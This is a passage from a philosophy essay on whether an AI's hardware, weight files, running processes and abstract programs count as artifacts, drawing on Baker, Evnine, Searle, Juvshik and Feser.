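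The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker would reject step 4 for another reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that when a thing is in the right circumstances, a new thing with new causal powers can come to exist, as when painted metal becomes a stop sign. But she also holds that a stop sign cannot exist unless somebody intends to make one, so the new object would still be an artifact.

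Step 2 needs a qualification for computers made with neurons, because living cells have ends of their own. At most, the argument could show that the apparatus is an artifact with natural parts, like a hammock made of living vines.

The argument also gives different results for the four things that "the AI" can name.

The argument works well for the hardware, but it relies almost entirely on steps 1 and 2. If people arranged the hardware for an end that its materials lack, it is an artifact even without step 3's claim about computation.

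Like the yogurt, a file of weights is an artifact because engineers set up a process to produce it. The file performs no computation while in storage, so step 3 needs rewording. The charges in the storage device represent certain numbers only because someone chose a file format, and under a different format the same charges would represent other numbers.

**The running process.** Step 1 fits a process badly, since a process is something the hardware does, not something made of hardware. Simon Evnine counts actions as artifacts because an agent's intention governs them, so a company that runs a chatbot for its customers might produce an artifact of this sort. The difficulty about organisation is greatest for the process, because the causes and effects among the voltages occur only while the machine is running. An Aristotelian would answer that a process has no nature apart from that of the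 thing undergoing it, so the question is again about the hardware.

The argument from observer-relativity doesn't apply to an abstract program, because an abstract program has no physical states to interpret. If people create programs, as philosophers who class software as an artifact believe, then a program is an artifact because people made it. If a program is a mathematical object that exists whether or not anyone thinks of it, then nobody made it, and it is neither an artifact nor a natural substance. Training makes the second view more tempting, since engineers seem to discover a network's algorithm more than they write it.

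### Does the chip need Searle?

A chip meets the standard definition of an artifact because a manufacturer intentionally makes it, by modifying materials, for a purpose. This conclusion doesn't require a theory of computation. Two imaginary cases show that Searle's thesis has little bearing on whether something is an artifact.

In the first case, a factory makes the chip as usual, but Searle is wrong and the chip computes whether or not anyone interprets it, just as a heart pumps blood. The chip is still an artifact, as a carburettor is. In the second case, Searle is right, but lightning has fused the chip out of sand, and a passer-by works out how to read its voltages as sums. The chip now computes relative to the passer-by, but it is not an artifact, at least until someone takes it away and puts it to use. Juvshik discusses a similar case, in which lightning turns a tree in a swamp into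 an exact copy of a Honda Civic. Juvshik denies that the copy is a car, but thinks that intuitions about such far-fetched cases are unreliable and that the best theory of artifacts should decide.

The standard definition differs slightly from the Aristotelian one. Water that a chemist makes to demonstrate a reaction meets the standard definition, because the chemist produces it intentionally, by modifying materials, for a purpose, yet Feser counts the water as natural. To show that a chip is an artifact in the Aristotelian sense, one must also show that its materials acquire no new nature when people arrange them. Feser argues that they don't, because the chip's ends come from outside it and its powers reduce to those of its parts as arranged. He can defend both points without claiming that computation is observer-relative. Even if the chip added numbers in its own right, its adding would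 still consist in the switching of its parts.
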